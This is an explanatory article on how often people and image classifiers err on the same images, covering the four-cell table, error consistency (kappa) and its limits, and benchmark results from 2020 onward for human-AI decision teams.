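# Error diversity between humans and vision models in human-AI teams

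## What it means for a person and a vision model to make different mistakes

Error diversity is the degree to which two classifiers, whether people or models, are wrong on different images. It matters for human-AI teams, in which a person and a model both contribute to the same decision, such as a radiologist and a program that reads mammograms, or a border officer and a face-matching system. When one partner tends to be right where the other is wrong, the pair could be right more often than either alone.

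An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one category from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled images. For each new image, the network computes a probability for every category and outputs the most probable one as its answer. The probability of that category is the network's confidence score for the image. Accuracy is the share of images in a whole set for which the answer matches the true label, so a classifier with 95% accuracy can still give a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99.

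*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) compared how people and five classifiers sorted 1,200 photographs of objects into 16 categories, such as chair, oven, dog and bird. Each photograph was distorted with four strengths of noise. The classifiers produced 16 probabilities per image. People can't sensibly be asked for that, so the participants picked one category and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. On some images, all six people who looked were right and highly confident, while at least four of the five classifiers were wrong. On others, at most one of the six people was right, while at least four classifiers were right. The classifiers were network designs from the 2010s, but this difference in mistakes is what makes a mixed team attractive.

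### Three ways to form a team

A team needs a way to reach a single answer from two. One way is to have the person and the model answer separately, then merge their answers with a formula that weights each by its confidence. If the person is highly confident that the picture shows a cat, while the model gives dog a confidence of 0.55 and cat 0.40, a reasonable formula returns cat.

A routing rule picks either the person or the model for each image and uses that partner's answer unchanged. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested several such rules on text questions. The simplest uses the model's answer if the model's confidence reaches a threshold, and the human's answer otherwise. This rule can save labour because the person only has to look at cases where the model is unsure.

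Most often, though, the model recommends an answer and the person then makes the final decision, which *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) calls AI-assisted decision-making. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people made the final decision after receiving the model's input in more than 95% of the systems.

In the last arrangement, the person sees the model's answer, which may change their own for better or worse. A formula or a routing rule can use answers the person gave without seeing the model's, so the model doesn't affect the person's mistakes.

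### The four cells

Suppose a person and a classifier label the same 1,000 images without seeing each other's answers. The person gets 800 right and the model gets 850 right. These totals don't show how many images both got wrong. To find out, we can mark each answer right or wrong, then count the images that both got right, only the person got right, only the model got right, and both got wrong. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) uses these four counts for any pair of classifiers.

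| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 709 | 91 | 800 |
| Person wrong | 141 | 59 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The person and the model are both right on 709 images, where the team only has to keep the correct answer. Only the person is right on another 91, so a team that starts from the model's 850 correct answers can improve by taking the person's answer on those images. The model can add 141 correct answers to the person's 800, but a person who overrules it on those images replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

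In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) take the standpoint of someone who already has a model. They call the share of items that only the human gets right the opportunity, and the share that only the model gets right the risk. They measured both on 3,957 text items that bear on the oversight of AI systems, comparing small committees of people with Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The committees and Sonnet had similar accuracy, 62.5% and 65.3%, but they were not always right on the same items. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%.

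Both the person and the model get the remaining 59 images wrong, so even someone who always chose the better of their two answers would get only 941 of the 1,000 right. A formula that uses all the model's probabilities, or a person who takes a second look, may occasionally reach a correct answer that neither gave at first, but anyone setting up a team shouldn't count on it.

Filling in the table requires images with known true labels, and human answers given before the person saw the model's. Both are usually unavailable in daily use. Without them, an observer can see whether the two answers agree and how confident each partner is, but not which cell the image belongs to.

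### Independent and correlated errors

The same two accuracies fit many different tables. Each row below keeps the person at 800 and the model at 850.

| How the errors fall | Both right | Only the person | Only the model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person also misses every image the model misses | 800 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Running example | 709 | 91 | 141 | 59 |
| Independent errors | 680 | 120 | 170 | 30 |
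| No image defeats both | 650 | 150 | 200 | 0 |

Errors are independent when one partner's failure on an image doesn't change the probability that the other fails on it. The expected rate of shared errors is then the product of the two error rates. If the person is wrong on 20% of images and the model on 15%, both should be wrong on 3%, or 30 out of 1,000. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses independence as the baseline for error consistency (κ), which measures how much two classifiers fail on the same images beyond what chance would produce.

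Errors are positively correlated when a failure by one partner makes a failure by the other more likely. In the running example, the person and the model are both wrong on the same 59 images, rather than the 30 expected if their errors were independent. The model is right on 85% of all images but on only 70.5% of those the person gets wrong (141 of 200). If their errors were negatively correlated, the model would be right on more than 85% of the images the person gets wrong, and both would be wrong on fewer than 30.

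Whether a person and a model make different mistakes is a matter of degree. The person and the model in the example share more errors than expected by chance, but exactly one of them is right on 232 images.

The interest in independence goes back to at least 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group that decides a two-way question by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the modern statement of his theorem. If each voter has the same probability of being right, that probability exceeds one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. With three independent voters who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, since all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two in another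 38.4%.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that voters err independently. Voters who never talk to each other can still err together because they share evidence, concepts and working conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such common causes usually make errors positively correlated. For a person and a classifier, a blurred or badly lit photograph is an obvious common cause. The theorem also doesn't help a team of two, because there is no majority when they disagree. The team then has to decide some other way, such as by confidence, a rule or the judgement of one member.

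Machine learning took up the same idea in ensembles, groups of classifiers whose outputs a program combines. Two well-known methods, bagging and boosting, train the members on different samples of the data, and boosting favours the examples that earlier members got wrong. Kuncheva and Whitaker report a result by Tumer and Ghosh on what this buys. Take L equally good classifiers, average their outputs, and look only at the error above the lowest that the task allows. Averaging multiplies that excess error by

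(1 + δ(L − 1)) / L,

where δ is the correlation between the members' errors. For a pair this is (1 + δ)/2. Uncorrelated errors cut the excess in half, a correlation of 0.4 leaves 70% of it, and a correlation of 1 leaves all of it. The derivation needs independence assumptions that real classifiers violate, so it is better read as a direction than as a forecast. And Kuncheva and Whitaker's own experiments, which compared ten measures of diversity with the accuracy of the combined group, left them doubtful that such measures are much use for building ensembles in practice.

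Correlation between the person's errors and the model's also matters when the person does not know how good the model is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines when a person making numerical forecasts can adopt a rule for using the model's forecast that is guaranteed to do better than ignoring it. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, such a rule exists as long as the model's forecasts track the truth to some minimum degree. If the errors are positively correlated, the model must be good enough, and the person's own forecasts noisy enough, to outweigh the shared error. In the paper's data, the errors of people and language models were positively correlated, which is the harder case.

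### The same image or the same wrong answer

The four cells record only whether the person and the model were each right or wrong, so they don't show whether two wrong answers were the same. For example, if a photograph shows a cat and the person says dog, the model is also wrong whether it says dog or bear, but only dog is the same wrong answer.

When a person and a vision model give different wrong answers, their team can see the disagreement and send the image to somebody else, but when they agree, the team can't tell from the answers alone whether both are right or both are wrong. If there are only two categories, such as cancer and no cancer, partners who are both wrong must have given the same answer, and whenever they disagree one of them is right.

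Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, object that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement and so overstates how alike two classifiers are. Whether that is a fault depends on how the measure is used. Counting the images that both partners get wrong requires knowing only whether each answer was right, but using disagreement to flag possible errors also requires knowing which labels they chose.

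A model can differ from people in which images it gets wrong but resemble them in the wrong labels it chooses. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared people with current vision models on distorted photographs and measured these two kinds of similarity separately. On mildly distorted images, two people failed on the same pictures more consistently than a person and a model did. Yet when a person and a model were both wrong, several models chose the person's wrong label nearly as often as a second person would have.

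### Three standards of success

Joint accuracy is the share of images on which the team's final answer is right. It can be compared with the accuracy of the person alone, the model alone, or the better of the two. In the running example, these baselines are 800, 850 and 850 correct answers. A team that gets 830 right does better than the person alone but worse than the model alone.

Complementarity here has the same meaning as in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*: the team does better than the better partner alone, which is the strictest standard. Vaccaro and colleagues call this synergy, and they call an improvement over the person alone augmentation. They describe an experiment in which the same design was used for two tasks. On photographs of birds, people alone reached 81% accuracy, the model 73% and the two together 90%, which is synergy. On fake hotel reviews, people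 alone reached 55%, the model 73% and the two together 69%, which is augmentation without synergy because the team did much better than people alone but worse than the model.

The second outcome is closer to the average. The 106 experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and cover many tasks besides images. On average, the human-AI combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23.

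The right standard depends on the alternative to the team. Where law or safety requires a person to decide, the model will never work alone, so beating the person is a fair test. If an organisation already runs the model unattended and is deciding whether to pay for a reviewer, the team has to beat the model. Steyvers and colleagues require their mixed pair to beat both a pair of people and a pair of models, which tests whether to add a person or a model as a second opinion. A pair can pass one of these tests and fail another.

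### The chance to correct and the need to notice

Low overlap puts more images into the two cells where one partner can correct the other, but it doesn't ensure that the correction happens. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) divides the accuracy of a person who takes advice into three parts: cases where both are right, cases where only the person is right and rejects the advice, and cases where only the model is right and the person accepts it. In the running example, the first part is 709 images however the person handles disagreements, provided that an answer both partners give is kept. A person who accepts every answer from the model adds the 141 images that only the model got right, for a total of 850. A person who ignores the model adds the 91 that only the person got right, for a total of 800.

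To do better than the model, the person has to tell the cases apart without knowing which cell an image is in. Each of the 91 images on which the person gives up a correct answer for the model's wrong one is an unnoticed error, and the team loses the diversity that the person brought to that image.

Shi and colleagues found signs of this loss in their text tasks. Unassisted committees were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 20.6% for committees that had seen a short list of Sonnet's candidate answers. The comparison was observational, so it does not prove that seeing the list caused the drop. The drop barely shows in overall accuracy, which went from 62.5% to 61.7%, because the assisted committees did better on the items that Sonnet got right.

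## Measuring whether they err on the same images

The number of errors that two classifiers share depends on their accuracy as well as their similarity. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 90.5% of images, even if their errors are independent (Athreya and Malladi, 2026, *More Accurate, Less Human*). Error consistency (κ) corrects for this chance agreement. Geirhos and colleagues adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a 1960 measure of how far two people agree when they sort the same items into categories.

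### The calculation

1. Show the same images to the person and the model, and record one answer from each before either sees the other's.
2. Mark every answer right or wrong against the true label.
3. Find the observed agreement, which is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. In the running example this is (709 + 59) / 1,000 = 0.768.
4. Find the agreement to expect from independent errors. If p1 and p2 are the two accuracies, it is p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2). Here that is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71.
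5. Calculate κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). Here κ = (0.768 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.2.

The denominator, 0.29, is the most by which agreement could exceed the level expected by chance, and the person and the model reach a fifth of it. A κ of 1 means that they succeed and fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means that their errors are independent. A negative κ means that each tends to succeed where the other fails.

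A reader can rebuild the four cells from κ and both accuracies when a publication leaves out the counts. Running steps 4 and 5 backwards gives the observed agreement, 0.768. The share of images that both get right is then (0.768 + 0.80 + 0.85 − 1) / 2 = 0.709, and the other three cells follow by subtraction.

Athreya and Malladi show that when several people have seen each image, κ can also be written in terms of difficulty, as 2 × covariance / (1 − expected agreement). The covariance measures how far the model's successes fall on the images that most people get right. A high κ therefore means that the images that are hard for people are also hard for the model.

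This makes κ sensitive to the mix of images. Suppose that a test has 500 easy images, on which the person and the model are each right 95% of the time, and 500 hard ones, on which each is right 55% of the time. If their errors are independent within each half, κ is 0 in both halves but 0.21 over all 1,000 images, because both partners do worse on the hard half. The combined figure is the relevant one for a team that will see this mix at work, while the separate figures show whether the partners share weaknesses beyond general difficulty. Xu and colleagues, in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, advise against pooling levels of difficulty. In their data, difficulty shaped the pattern of people's errors more than the type of distortion did.

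### Unequal accuracies limit κ

A person who gets 800 images right and a model that gets 850 right must differ on at least 50. Geirhos and colleagues give 1 − |p1 − p2| as the general upper limit on observed agreement. This is 0.95 in the running example, so κ can't exceed (0.95 − 0.71) / 0.29, or about 0.83. Agreement also can't fall below |p1 + p2 − 1|, which is 0.65 here, so κ can't fall below about −0.21. The κ of 0.2 should be compared with this range of possible values rather than with a range of −1 to 1.

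Larger gaps in accuracy severely limit κ. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) shows that two observers whose accuracies differ by d can't have a κ above (1 − d)² / (1 + d²), however accurate they are. A gap of 20 percentage points limits κ to 0.62, and a gap of 40 points limits it to 0.31.

On the line drawings that Geirhos and colleagues used, ten people averaged 87% accuracy, while ResNet-50, a widely used network design, reached 14%. For a person of average accuracy, that gap alone keeps κ below 0.05. A κ near zero on those drawings is therefore weak evidence that the person and the network find different drawings hard. Qian and colleagues raise this objection about the same data and add that models trained on more images may have a higher κ with people partly because their accuracy is closer to human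 accuracy.

The problem is worst when one partner makes no errors. If the model is right on every image, the observed and expected agreement both equal the person's accuracy. The numerator is then zero, so κ is 0 unless the person is also right on every image, in which case the formula divides zero by zero. A κ of 0 can therefore mean either that errors are independent or that one partner made none, and the two cases can be distinguished only by checking the accuracies.

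### Reading κ as copying

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ by imagining that one classifier copies the other's result, right or wrong, on a share c of the images and answers independently with the same accuracy on the rest. The two always agree on the copied images and agree at the expected rate e on the others, so the observed agreement is c + (1 − c)e. Putting this into the formula for κ gives exactly c. For two classifiers of equal accuracy, a κ of 0.2 is therefore what we would see if one copied a fifth of its results from the other. This is more concrete than "a fifth of the agreement beyond chance", though classifiers in a real test don't copy each other.

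If the accuracies differ, κ equals c multiplied by a correction factor:

(1 − p1² − (1 − p1)²) / (1 − expected agreement),

where p1 is the accuracy of the classifier that the other one copies. The answer now depends on who copies whom. In the running example, the factor is 1.10 if the model copies the person, which makes the copied share 18%. If the person copies the model, the factor is 0.88 and the share is 23%. The two accuracies are close here, so the choice matters little.

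The factor is exactly 1 when the copied classifier is right on half the images. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several models with people on images that people get right about half the time. Their rule of thumb for planning a test is less strict, with a target accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%. People who fail half the time tend to lose motivation, and near-perfect accuracy leaves too few errors to analyse.

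### Choosing the images and the viewing conditions

Geirhos and colleagues took their data from an earlier experiment with ten people. Each image stayed on the screen for 200 milliseconds, and the person then chose one of 16 categories.

People get roughly one glance at an image shown for 200 milliseconds, since they take about that long to begin moving their eyes to another part of it. The short viewing time also makes them err often enough to provide errors to compare. But somebody who can study an image for a minute will make fewer errors, and perhaps different ones. A κ from a 200-millisecond test doesn't apply to a radiologist at a workstation, so a prospective team should measure κ at the viewing time the job allows.

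The 16 categories are broad, such as dog, car and chair. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 narrow classes, including many dog breeds. Few people could name all of those classes, so a test that used them would mostly measure vocabulary. To get a network's answer in the broad categories, Geirhos and colleagues averaged its probabilities over the narrow classes within each category and took the category with the highest average.

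Qian and colleagues object to this step. On the line drawings, they found that the averaging left the networks with strong preferences for certain categories. Two classifiers that overuse the same answers will tend to be right and wrong together, which raises κ even if they use no more similar evidence from the images. When they replaced the averaging with a decision rule fitted to the data, the very high κ values between networks fell. Geirhos and colleagues, however, describe the averaging as optimal. Someone setting up a team can avoid the dispute by scoring the answers the model will give in use, including any category preferences they reflect.

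Distorted images are useful because people and networks make too few errors on ordinary photographs to compare. Both were right about 96% of the time on such photographs in this 16-way task. In a set of 160, each would make about six errors, and if the errors were independent, the expected number of images that both got wrong would be 0.26. Geirhos and colleagues therefore relied mainly on line drawings, black silhouettes and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

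Images can also be too distorted for this comparison. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* groups distorted images by how far human accuracy falls below its level on undistorted ones. In the most extreme group, people were guessing and no longer agreed on which images were hard. Xu and colleagues leave such images out because there is no consistent human pattern to compare a model with. Results on moderately distorted images don't establish how a team will do on ordinary ones, either. That requires a test on the kind of images the team will work with, and if both partners are very accurate, the test will need many more images to collect enough errors.

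Each person should see the images in a different random order. People tire and make more slips late in a session, so if everyone sees the same images last, their slips will fall on the same images and people will seem more alike than they are. Fatigue doesn't affect a model, so a fixed order would raise agreement between people but not between people and the model, making the model seem less human than it is.

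### People as the reference level

A κ of 0.3 between a person and a model is hard to judge without knowing the κ between two people on the same images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore report κ between people as well as between people and networks. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* divides each model's agreement with people by the agreement among people under the same distortion, so a score of 1 means the model agrees with people as much as they agree with each other.

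The reference level is an average over people who differ a good deal. Athreya and Malladi calculated it for ten people who had named objects from 80 silhouettes. The mean κ over the 45 pairs was 0.489, but individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. How human a model looks could therefore depend heavily on which person it is compared with.

They also checked whether it is easier to match a group than an individual. One can average a model's κ with each person, or calculate κ once against the share of people who got each image right. For 45 models, the two methods never differed by more than 0.013. Scoring each person against the other nine gave a mean of 0.487, almost the same as the average over pairs. Either method is adequate for a general statement about a model, but for a team, the relevant κ is the one between the model and the person who will work with it.

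### How many images a test needs

A single κ value doesn't show how precise the estimate is, and Klein and colleagues point out that several studies have published κ without a confidence interval. They recommend bootstrapping, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data already collected. For a test with 1,000 images, a researcher draws 1,000 of them at random, allowing repeats, and keeps the person's and the model's results for each image together. The researcher then recalculates both accuracies and κ. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the κ values form the interval.

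For the running example, the interval is roughly 0.13 to 0.27. With only 160 test images and the same proportions in the four cells, it would be about 0.02 to 0.38, which is consistent with anything from nearly independent errors to substantial overlap.

Klein and colleagues also simulated pairs of classifiers with a true κ of 0.5. With 400 images, the interval was still about 0.2 wide, which is two thirds of the range that *LAION-C* (2025) reports for people and models on its distorted images (0.15 to 0.45). The width shrinks only with the square root of the number of images, so 1,000 images reduce it to about 0.13. Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 answers from each classifier as a compromise between precision and the effort people can reasonably make.

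When accuracy is near perfect, the κ estimates are biased as well as imprecise. In some random samples one partner will make no errors, so κ is 0, which pulls the results below the true value.

To test whether κ differs from zero, one can simulate two independent classifiers with the measured accuracies and see how far κ varies from zero by chance. At the accuracies in the running example, κ for independent classifiers would stay within about 0.06 of zero in 95% of tests with 1,000 images, and within about 0.15 in 95% of tests with 160. Geirhos and colleagues used such simulations because Cohen's original formula for the confidence interval is wrong, although many later publications still use it.

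The bootstrap resamples images, so its interval shows how κ might change with other images of the same kind, but not with another person. The spread among Athreya and Malladi's pairs suggests that κ could vary more between people than between sets of images. A test with several people can report the range between them alongside the interval.

When Klein and colleagues added intervals to an earlier comparison of 52 models with people, every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so they concluded that the data could not separate the models. But checking for overlap is a cautious test, because all the models answered the same images and a hard set affects them all. Athreya and Malladi note that resampling the difference between two models gives a tighter result. A better way to choose between two models is therefore to calculate κ for both on each random sample,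 subtract one from the other, and check whether the interval for the difference excludes zero.

### Measures that use the wrong labels

κ counts even two different wrong labels as agreement. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, compare it to marking a multiple-choice exam. If two students fail the same question, that may only mean that the question is hard, but if they keep choosing the same wrong option, they probably share a misunderstanding.

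Their misclassification agreement covers only the images that both partners get wrong. It is the share of these images on which the two wrong labels match, corrected for the matches expected by chance given how often each partner uses each label. In the running example, there are 59 such images. If the labels match on 20 of them and six matches would be expected by chance, misclassification agreement is (20 − 6) / (59 − 6), or 0.26.

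With so few images, chance could shift that figure by more than 0.1 in either direction. Misclassification agreement is therefore unreliable when accuracy is high and shared errors are rare. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues found that κ can mislead when images are strongly degraded, because some pairs of classifiers had a high κ but seldom chose the same wrong label. They suggest that such test sets may contain too few images on which one partner could do better than the other. Misclassification agreement is useless in a task with only two categories, because two wrong answers always match.

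The same paper proposes a looser measure, class-level error similarity, for partners that never saw the same images. It compares how each partner's errors spread over the categories, such as how often each calls a cat a dog, and works with old records that contain only a confusion matrix. But two partners with the same pattern of errors may still mislabel different images, so this measure can't fill in the four cells.

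Goel and colleagues combine right and wrong answers in a single number, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. For each image, they multiply the probabilities that the two classifiers give to the same category and add up the products over all categories. The sum is the chance that the two would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. The average over all images replaces the observed agreement in the formula for κ. The expected agreement becomes

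p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2) / (C − 1),

where C is the number of categories, and p1 and p2 are now the average probabilities that the classifiers give to the right answer. The division by C − 1 reflects the assumption that independent classifiers spread their errors evenly over the wrong categories.

The measure uses probabilities, which are meant to keep near-ties from distorting it. A classifier that gives cat 0.49 and dog 0.51 is almost identical to one that gives cat 0.51 and dog 0.49, yet their top answers differ. A person who names one category gives no such probabilities, so that answer counts as 1 and all the others as 0. In the running example, if the model's top answers are treated the same way and there are 16 categories, the measure is 0.15 when 20 of the 59 shared errors match. It would be 0.08 if none matched and 0.27 if all did, while κ would be 0.2 in all three cases. The measure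 assumes that errors are evenly spread, but real confusions cluster (people and models mistake cats for dogs more often than for ovens). It therefore probably underestimates how often errors match by chance and comes out somewhat too high.

The simplest alternative is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of right and wrong answers. It is 0.203 in the running example, and it equals κ whenever the two accuracies are equal. Unequal accuracies also lower its maximum, here to 0.84. It adds little as a description of overlap, but it is convenient when correcting for unreliable answers. It differs from the latent correlation (ρ), which concerns the confidence signals behind the answers.

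| Measure | What counts as agreement | Running example, with 20 matching labels among 59 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Error consistency (κ) | Both right or both wrong | 0.20 |
| Correlation of errors | Both right or both wrong | 0.20 |
| Misclassification agreement | The same wrong label, on shared errors only | 0.26 |
| Chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement | The same label, right or wrong | 0.15 |

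The two accuracies and κ are enough to estimate how often one partner could correct the other. The label-based measures are for teams that will treat disagreement as a warning.

### Careless answers and shared strategies

People press the wrong key, lose concentration and guess, and the resulting errors affect κ like any others. If a person and a model fail on exactly the same 150 of 1,000 images, κ is 1. If the person is then careless on a random tenth of the images and gets all of those wrong, they add errors on 85 of the 850 images that both had right. κ drops to 0.73, even though neither partner sees the images any differently.

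All 85 of those images move into the cell where only the model is right. The model can correct these slips, but so could the same person by looking again. The slips add nothing to the cell where only the person is right, which contains the images on which a person can improve on the model. Lucky guesses do add to that cell. A random guess is right one time in 16 in the experiment that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, and half the time in a task with two categories.

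High overlap is just as open to interpretation, because Geirhos and colleagues regard similar errors as necessary for a shared strategy but not as proof of one. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, two algorithms that sort in different ways but always return the same list. A person and a model may likewise both fail on a blurred photograph for unrelated reasons, then make different errors on another kind of image.

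Their claim that a κ of zero shows that two strategies differ is too strong for real data. A careless person could use the same strategy as the model and still have a low κ with it, and a model that makes no errors has a κ of zero with everyone.

Having each person label the same images twice can show whether their disagreements with the model reflect a real difference or carelessness. They get no feedback, and the second round comes in a new random order, after enough time to forget the first answers. If a person's two rounds agree closely with each other but not with the model, the difference is real. If the two rounds agree with each other barely more than with the model, most of the apparent difference is noise.

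Qian and colleagues apply the same logic to recordings from monkey brains and to the internal activity of networks. They divide the correlation between two observers by the geometric mean of each observer's correlation with itself. A model that always gives the same answer to the same image has a self-correlation of 1, so the correction depends only on the person's. In the running example, if the person's two rounds correlate at 0.9, the corrected correlation with the model is 0.203 / √0.9, or 0.21, which is almost unchanged. If they correlate at only 0.25, the corrected value is 0.41, about twice the raw value. The correction assumes that slips in the two rounds are independent. A person who remembers their first answers will seem more reliable than they are, and the correction will be too small.

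Having people label every image twice doubles the human work, but repeating a random subset of a few hundred images gives a rough estimate of each person's agreement with themselves. Without any repeats, agreement between different people serves as a cautious substitute. It is usually lower than a person's agreement with themselves because it also reflects real differences between individuals.

The second round also helps to interpret individual cells. Of the 141 images that only the model got right, the person probably slipped on those they get right the second time. Of the 91 that only the person got right, they will get some wrong the second time, which suggests that the first answer was partly luck. Lucky answers count the same as any others in the four cells, but a person who was guessing has little reason to keep their answer once the model disagrees.

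## How much human and model errors overlap in published tests

In most published tests, a person and a vision model share more errors than chance would produce, but fewer than two people do. The gap between human-model and human-human overlap depends on the images and on how the model was trained, and a few recent models have closed it on one task.

### The first results, from 2020

When Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency, they compared ten people with sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Convolutional networks, the standard design for image classifiers in the 2010s, detect small local patterns and combine them layer by layer. The comparison also included CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections inspired by the brain, which then led Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to the primate visual system.

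The largest test used 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine one object's shape with another's texture. An answer counted as correct only if it named the shape.

| Pair | κ on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S misclassified largely the same images as ResNet-50, which has no feedback connections. The highest κ between CORnet-S and any person was below the lowest κ between two people. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, had a slightly higher κ with people than CORnet-S or ResNet-50 did, and accuracy on ImageNet explained almost none of the variation in κ with people among the sixteen networks.

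The networks' low accuracy accounts for part of this result. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports that when people name either the shape or the texture of a cue-conflict image, they name the shape 96% of the time, while ResNet-50 does so 21% of the time. Only the shape counts as correct, so ResNet-50 gets at most 21% of these images right. If people got 80% right, κ could not exceed about 0.12. The high κ between networks was possible because their accuracies are closer together.

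Overlap with people was higher on silhouettes, where the networks averaged 54% accuracy and people 75%. There, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also had a higher κ with people, and ImageNet accuracy explained about a quarter of the variation in κ. On ordinary photographs these networks had a lower κ with people, but that comparison is based on two people who made very few errors.

On all three kinds of altered image (cue-conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes), two networks shared more errors than two people did. The highest κ was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on line drawings. These networks have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently, so different designs were clearly not enough to make their errors differ.

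### The 2021 benchmark and its reanalysis

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 kinds of distortion, with 85,120 answers from 90 people. Some of the new models were trained on as many as 940 million images, compared with about a million in the usual ImageNet set. Others were vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches and relates every patch to every other.

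CLIP came closest to people, with an average κ of 0.281. OpenAI trained this vision transformer to match 400 million web images with their accompanying text. ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.208, and the lowest value was 0.138. Klein and colleagues put the difference between human-human and human-model κ in this benchmark at roughly 0.2.

Noisy Student, which was trained on 300 million images, was the most accurate model but not the most similar to people. It got 83% of the distorted images right, compared with 71% for CLIP. It was also far more accurate than people, and its κ with them was only 0.169. The difference in accuracy lowers that κ somewhat.

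The average over 17 distortions combines two patterns. On sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images, people were more accurate than most models, and a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its κ with people. On the other twelve sets, which included noisy, low-contrast and rotated images, models tended to be more accurate than people, and the more accurate models shared no more errors with people than the less accurate ones did. The second pattern is encouraging for teams whose model is already more accurate than the person, because making the model even more accurate need not make its errors more like the person's.

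The gap between people and models remained when Klein and colleagues resampled these data, although it may exist partly because two people are usually closer in accuracy than a person and a model. The resampling could not distinguish neighbouring models, but on average about 94% of all pairs kept their original order, so the broad division between high and low κ is fairly stable.

The same uncertainty affects Brain-Score, which uses the 2021 data as one of its tests. A version of CLIP ranked first there too, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second. Differences of one or two hundredths in published κ values are therefore too small to guide a buyer's choice.

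### Difficulty changes which models resemble people

Averaging over many levels of distortion can also hide changes in how the models rank. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu and colleagues applied their grouping by human difficulty to 14 of the image sets from the 2021 benchmark. They used a clustering method to define four levels of difficulty based on the drop in people's log odds of a right answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers).

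The comparison covered 31 models from three families: convolutional networks, vision transformers trained on labelled images, and vision-language models trained on images paired with text. The score was the average of κ and misclassification agreement, divided by the same average for two people.

| Level | Effect on people | Families closest to people |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Little or no loss of accuracy | Not ranked, because there are too few errors |
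| Near | Moderate loss | Vision-language models and convolutional networks, ahead of vision transformers |
| Far | Large loss | Vision-language models and vision transformers, ahead of convolutional networks |
| Extreme | Guessing | Not ranked, because people no longer agree |

On blurred and noisy images, the κ between people and convolutional networks fell almost to zero at the far level. A convolutional network that makes errors similar to people's on slightly degraded photographs may therefore make quite different ones when the camera is badly out of focus. For vision transformers, κ rose instead. The transformers were often more accurate than the convolutional networks on clear images but shared fewer errors with people at the near level.

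No model agreed with people nearly as much as two people agreed with each other at either level. The 31 models were from an older generation and did not include the large multimodal models of 2025 and 2026. The comparison also doesn't show whether differences between models come from design or training, because the convolutional networks had all learned from ImageNet, while the vision-language models had learned from far larger collections with text. Design seems to matter, since vision-language models that contain a convolutional network were closer to people at the near level than at the far level, as were convolutional networks on their own.

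### Larger and newer models

Evidence conflicts on whether scale increases the overlap between human and model errors. Among the 52 models in the 2021 benchmark, those trained on more images had a higher κ with people on average, by far more than chance would explain. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) continued the trend with a network of 22 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns. One version had the highest κ with people then reported for that benchmark.

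But direct comparisons within the 2021 benchmark are less clear. ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.208 after training on about a million images and 0.211 after training on 940 million. The larger of two vision transformers had a κ of 0.222 with a million images and 0.206 with 14 million. Given the uncertainty that Klein and colleagues found, neither difference is large enough to show that more data changed κ.

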